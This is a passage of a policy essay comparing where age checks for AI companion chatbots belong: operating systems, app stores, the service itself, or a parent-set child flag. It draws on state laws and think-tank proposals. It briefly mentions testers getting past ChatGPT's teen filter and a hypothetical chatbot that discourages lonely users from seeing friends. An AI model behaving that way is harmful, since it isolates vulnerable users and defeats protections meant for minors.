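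This rule is stricter on operators than the laws of Texas and California, which generally protect an operator that relies on a false signal in good faith. The stricter rule makes sense for chatbots, since a child's conversations can reveal their age when their phone's settings don't. But an operator that is liable when a signal is false has less reason to trust it, so it may ask adults for a face scan anyway.

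A companion guide, *Age Assurance Rules* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), adds that a duty to find out users' ages should always come with a duty to do something for minors, such as switching off a chatbot's long-term memory. Texas gives operators a user's age range without requiring them to make the chatbot gentler for minors, and California makes operators determine ages six months before most protections start.

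The Knight-Georgetown proposal would limit the burden on small companies by covering only services that have many users or pose the greatest risks. For companion chatbots, size would be a poor guide to risk. Chub AI and Nomi had few young users in Australia, but neither had any safety staff. A test based on risk would cover them, but a regulator would first have to find and assess them.

The conservative American Enterprise Institute also wants to make apps responsible. AEI's *Kids Online Safety Requires Precision, Not Centralization* points out that a check at download doesn't address later updates to the app. Texas makes stores ask parents for consent again, but a parent can only accept or refuse the new version.

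### A limited signal from the operating system

Winecoff and Cooper prefer a signal from operating systems to one from app stores because every app already requests information about the user or device from the operating system. Involving only one kind of company also avoids conflicting signals, since a phone, its operating system and its app store may come from three different firms.

They also object that app-store duties could entrench Apple and Google. Android users can install apps without a store, and a law that made every app get its age signal from one would make even those apps depend on a store. Some proposed laws, including bills in New York and Michigan, put duties on stores when the owner sets up the device. A rival store usually isn't on the phone at that point, and it may not have access to Apple's or Google's account system. Meanwhile the European Union, Japan and courts hearing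 lawsuits by Epic Games, a video game company, have been pushing the two companies to admit more competition.

The signal would contain only a broad age range, such as under 13, 13 to 17, or 18 and over. Apps would receive it only on request, and the operating system would have to provide it only to apps with a legal duty to act on users' ages. The law would also require technical safeguards, such as zero-knowledge proofs, where commercially feasible.

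These limits would keep flashlight apps from learning a teenager's age, which California's law doesn't do. With fewer age ranges, an app would also have fewer chances to learn a child's birthday. But a chatbot operator couldn't tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old, even though Adam's Law has different rules for them.

To keep apps from working out birthdays, some laws let them ask for an age range only once every 12 months. Eric Rescorla, lead author of the Knight-Georgetown Institute's technical report on age assurance, writes in Educated Guesswork's *How not to mandate device-based age assurance* that a user who has just turned 18 would then wait six months on average before an app could check again. He suggests letting users ask for an earlier update.

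A phone's age signal also depends on the birth date entered in its settings. Even if a parent enters the true date, a child can restore the phone to its factory settings and enter another. Rescorla would prevent this with a passcode that only the parent knows, which some parental controls already offer, but in March 2026 Rescorla found no age-signal law or bill that required one. More than 40% of Android devices run versions that no longer receive security updates, so Google would also struggle to add a signal to them.

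### Phones, laptops and browsers

Winecoff and Cooper give two reasons for leaving computers out. The first is that young people are most likely to be harmed on phones. They cite figures showing that 95% of American teenagers have access to a smartphone, and that 90% of British parents of 13- to 17-year-olds say their child goes online with a phone, while 59% say their child uses a laptop to do so. Phones also combine endless feeds with notifications that arrive at night.

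That evidence comes from general phone use and social media, and it fits chatbots less well. A companion chatbot can keep a lonely teenager talking for three hours without a feed or notifications, even in a laptop's browser. Phones still matter, because companion apps also send notifications and a teenager can take a phone to bed.

Evidence on chatbots, including Common Sense Media's survey, suggests a good deal of use on school computers and other devices. In a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, 31% of students had talked to AI for personal reasons on a device, tool or software from their school, according to CDT's summary. Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) reports the 31% as a share of only those students who had personal conversations with AI, which would be a smaller group. Neither version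 includes how much time students spend on each device, so nobody can yet say that the risk from chatbots is concentrated on phones.

The second reason, that phones are easier to control, is stronger. Most people get their phone apps from a store and can't alter the operating system. On a computer, a teenager can install a fresh copy of the operating system and enter a new birth date, and few manufacturers could prevent this.

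Exempting computers is reasonable if the operator has to check ages there another way. The proposal is about mobile apps, but the companion guide extends responsibility to website operators and names AI chatbots. Suppose 1,000 minors use a companion AI, 600 on phones and 400 on laptops, and the phone's age signal identifies 80% of those on phones. The operator misses the other 120. If it checks nobody on its website, it misses 520 minors in total. If its own check identifies 70% of the minors on laptops, it misses 240 in total.

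A signal for browsers would help, but no standard for one exists. Rescorla describes two possible designs: the browser sends the website the user's age range, or the website labels its material and the browser filters it. Pornography sites already use such a label. A label would suit a website that offers only sexual role-play, but a general chatbot's conversations can't be labeled in advance, so its operator would need the age range.

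### When the law bars minors altogether

Bills in Congress take both approaches. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, contrasts the SAFE BOTs Act, which sets rules for how chatbots behave, with the GUARD Act, which limits who may use companions. The Knight-Georgetown proposal would fit the SAFE BOTs Act much better than the GUARD Act.

The proposal's main argument against putting age checks in app stores or operating systems is that these can only allow or block an entire app. But a law that bans minors from companion apps requires exactly that, and a store can block the app before a minor ever sees the chatbot. Such a ban also makes the age signal less trustworthy. A 15-year-old has little reason to lie about her age if she would lose only a chatbot's memory, but much more if she would lose the companion she talks to every night.

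A store would still find it hard to enforce the ban against a general chatbot that can act as a companion. Blocking the app would also block uses such as homework help, and would leave the chatbot's website available. A ban therefore requires the operator to check ages too, and more accurately than safer defaults would require.

Winecoff and Cooper's guide, which also covers bans, describes what such a check might involve. Operators would have to offer several methods, with a maximum error rate for each and for the whole system. The overall rate matters because a minor can try one method after another. If three methods each miss 5% of minors and their errors are unrelated, about 14% of minors who try all three get through.

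The guide would also penalise operators for restricting too many adults, and require them to offer a prompt appeal that doesn't demand much more personal data. Operators would publish their results and test methods in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. New York's error limits and California's proposed reporting rules cover only minors whom the checks fail to identify.

Winecoff and Cooper reject perfect enforcement as a goal, even for bans, because it would require more sensitive data, repeated checks or locked-down devices, and could prevent parents from giving their own children access. The point about parents won't persuade legislators who want a ban because they consider companions unsafe for every child.

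### Pornhub's case for checking only the device

On 28 July 2026 Pornhub sent an open letter to more than 300 governors, attorneys general and legislators in nearly 30 states with age-check laws. Pornhub called the laws "performative, ineffective and unenforceable", according to Axios' *Pornhub urges Iowa to repeal age-verification law* (2026), and wanted Apple, Google and Microsoft to check users' ages instead.

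Under the plan described in Miami New Times' *Pornhub says DeSantis’ porn crackdown is backfiring*, every new phone, tablet and computer would start with restrictions for children, and adults would prove their age once in the device's settings. Websites would collect no documents. Fox 7 Austin's *Pornhub challenges effectiveness of Texas age-verification rules* reports Pornhub's argument that checks by websites send users to sites that ignore the law, and that authorities can't keep up because new sites keep appearing.

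Pornhub has an obvious interest in moving age checks to the device, because it lost nearly 80% of its British users after it introduced checks on its site, according to Biometric Update's *Aylo continues to argue site-level age verification is ineffective*. Its owner had already made the same request to the three companies in November 2025. Senator James Lankford (2026) replied that the company has no interest in protecting children. But some child-protection groups also support checks on the device. *DAAA Constitutional Analysis*, from the International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children, defends model legislation under which the operating system verifies a user's age and shares it with apps and services.

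For chatbots, the best argument for Pornhub's plan is that many operators appear to do nothing, as Reuters found in Australia. A device that blocked their websites would protect a child without the operators' help.

Devices have trouble recognising what to block. According to Educated Guesswork, filters either use a list of known sites, which blocks some harmless ones and misses some harmful ones, or try to detect forbidden material. A list might block a website that offers only sexual role-play, but it couldn't allow algebra and block romance inside ChatGPT. Software that looks for nudity would miss a romantic text message such as "I missed you". If the law also freed operators from responsibility, as Pornhub wants for pornography sites, OpenAI would have no legal reason to maintain a teen version.

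### The case for several layers

The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA) responded to Pornhub two days later (McConvey, 2026, *AVPA calls for layered age assurance ecosystem in response to Pornhub*). AVPA's *Why “Device-Only” age checks are a False Choice for lawmakers* (2026) argues that an operating system has information about the device, a store has information about the download, and only the service has information about what a person is trying to reach, so a check by the operating system or store doesn't replace one by the service.

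The association calls this the proximity principle and compares it to fencing off a hole instead of putting a warning sign at the gate of the building site. Periodic checks at the service can also show who is holding a shared tablet. In a shorter statement, AVPA calls device and service checks "complements, not rivals" and mentions second-hand devices as another gap.

The shared-tablet argument applies directly to chatbots, but it is harder to say when a chatbot should check age. A pornography site can check when a visitor arrives, whereas a companion's influence builds over months, and a conversation about homework may turn into one about love without the user opening a new page. An operator could create a clear point for the check by asking for stronger proof of age when a user turns on romantic role-play or long-term memory.

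The association's members would profit from more checks, and each added check can turn away more adults. The association replies that a person can prove her age once and reuse an anonymous proof. That reduces the trouble and the number of documents in circulation, but if the first check was wrong, reusing the proof can repeat the mistake, as with shared signals in Australia.

The association cites Britain, where 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites checked ages by June 2026, up from 41 in August 2025, and another ten blocked British users. These figures show that a regulator can get many operators to comply, but not that the checks kept minors away from pornography, since users also moved to sites without them. Chatbot operators may also respond differently.

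The association, like Winecoff and Cooper but unlike Pornhub, would keep the service responsible. It disagrees with Winecoff and Cooper mainly about app stores, whose new duties it welcomes.

### New America's gaps at each level

New America, a think tank in Washington, compared the three placements in February 2025 and also preferred checks at the service. It warned about the gaps that browsers and shared devices leave, and said a device check could give the device's maker a more invasive view of what people do offline. A service can limit its checks to material that the law restricts, so fewer people have to prove their age.

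The Knight-Georgetown proposal concedes that services aren't ready to check ages privately. It calls for shared technical standards and independent verifiers, so that users can choose who holds their data and no service learns their identity.

Checking age only for restricted material works for a chatbot that keeps erotica behind a separate setting. It works less well under New York's law, which restricts flattery, opinions and memory, because those are part of ordinary conversation. An operator would have to check the age of nearly every adult who wanted the normal version of the chatbot.

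A service check also does nothing when the operator ignores the law. A store can at least remove the app in that case, and eSafety has suggested it might demand this in Australia. Winecoff and Cooper's proposal has the same weakness as a service check because it doesn't require the operating system to block anything.

### The case against age checks for chatbots

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, thinks legislators are repeating a mistake they made with social media. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) opposes age checks for all users and bans for minors. Ambrose objects to the burden on adults and argues that bans would cut teenagers off from support at hours when no friend or relative is available, citing a Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health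 advice.

Ambrose also doubts that anyone can define the conversations that require a check. It is unclear, for example, whether a question about sexual orientation counts as a sexual conversation, or one about a historical massacre as a violent one. Operators that fear penalties will restrict too much, and parents, who know how mature their child is, will no longer get to decide.

ITIF supports some ways of learning a user's age. Ambrose praises OpenAI's age prediction as a voluntary measure and wants Congress to require a "child flag" in operating systems. A parent could switch it on when setting up a device or later, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it and block the child from that content. Adults would not have to do anything to use their own devices. Unlike Pornhub's plan, which treats every user as a child until they prove they are an adult,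 ITIF's treats users as adults unless a parent has set the flag.

The flag signals that a user is a minor, which is the more reliable kind of signal. It also avoids a problem that EFF sees in the CHATBOT Act, a Senate bill that states that it does not require age verification. The bill's duties depend on whether a company has reason to believe that a user is a minor, so companies would feel pressure to check everyone. A law could avoid that pressure by letting operators treat users without a flag as adults.

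But a child whose parents never find the setting has no protection, and a teenager who buys her own phone would also have none. The children whose parents miss it may be the ones with the least help at home. Somebody would still have to decide which conversations are age-restricted, and websites couldn't receive the flag until browsers could pass it on.

ITIF's case is strongest for protections that adults don't mind having too, such as crisis-line referrals, which an operator can give every user without knowing anyone's age. The case is weakest for romantic role-play, which many adults want and which an operator can't keep from minors without some idea of who they are.

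### Three choices for the product

How much a user's age matters also depends on what the operator must do with that information. In a 2025 article for Tech Policy Press, researchers at New York University described three options for legislators.

One option is to require a separate product for minors, with a more permissive one for adults. Parents can then see which chatbot their child is using, but teenagers who find the minors' version inferior may switch to a less regulated rival. Character.AI had a separate version for teenagers before it barred them from open-ended chat.

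Another option is to keep a single product and filter its replies by the user's age, which is roughly how ChatGPT's teen version works. This avoids splitting the market, but a model's replies vary, and determined users can get around the filter, as the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers did with ChatGPT's.

The third option, risk-based regulation, would require operators to test their models, publish reports and show how they reduce foreseeable harms. The law would not list forbidden content. Some states already take this approach in laws on the design of online services for children. It depends less on age checks because operators can fix some faults for users of all ages. For example, if tests show that a chatbot discourages lonely users from seeing their friends, the operator can correct that for adults as well as children.

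The researchers consider this approach more adaptable but underspecified and hard to enforce. A regulator would need to decide how many bad replies are too many, and in which tests. They expect legislators to combine parental controls, limits built in by developers and age checks, and remain sceptical of such laws because of the risks to privacy and free speech.
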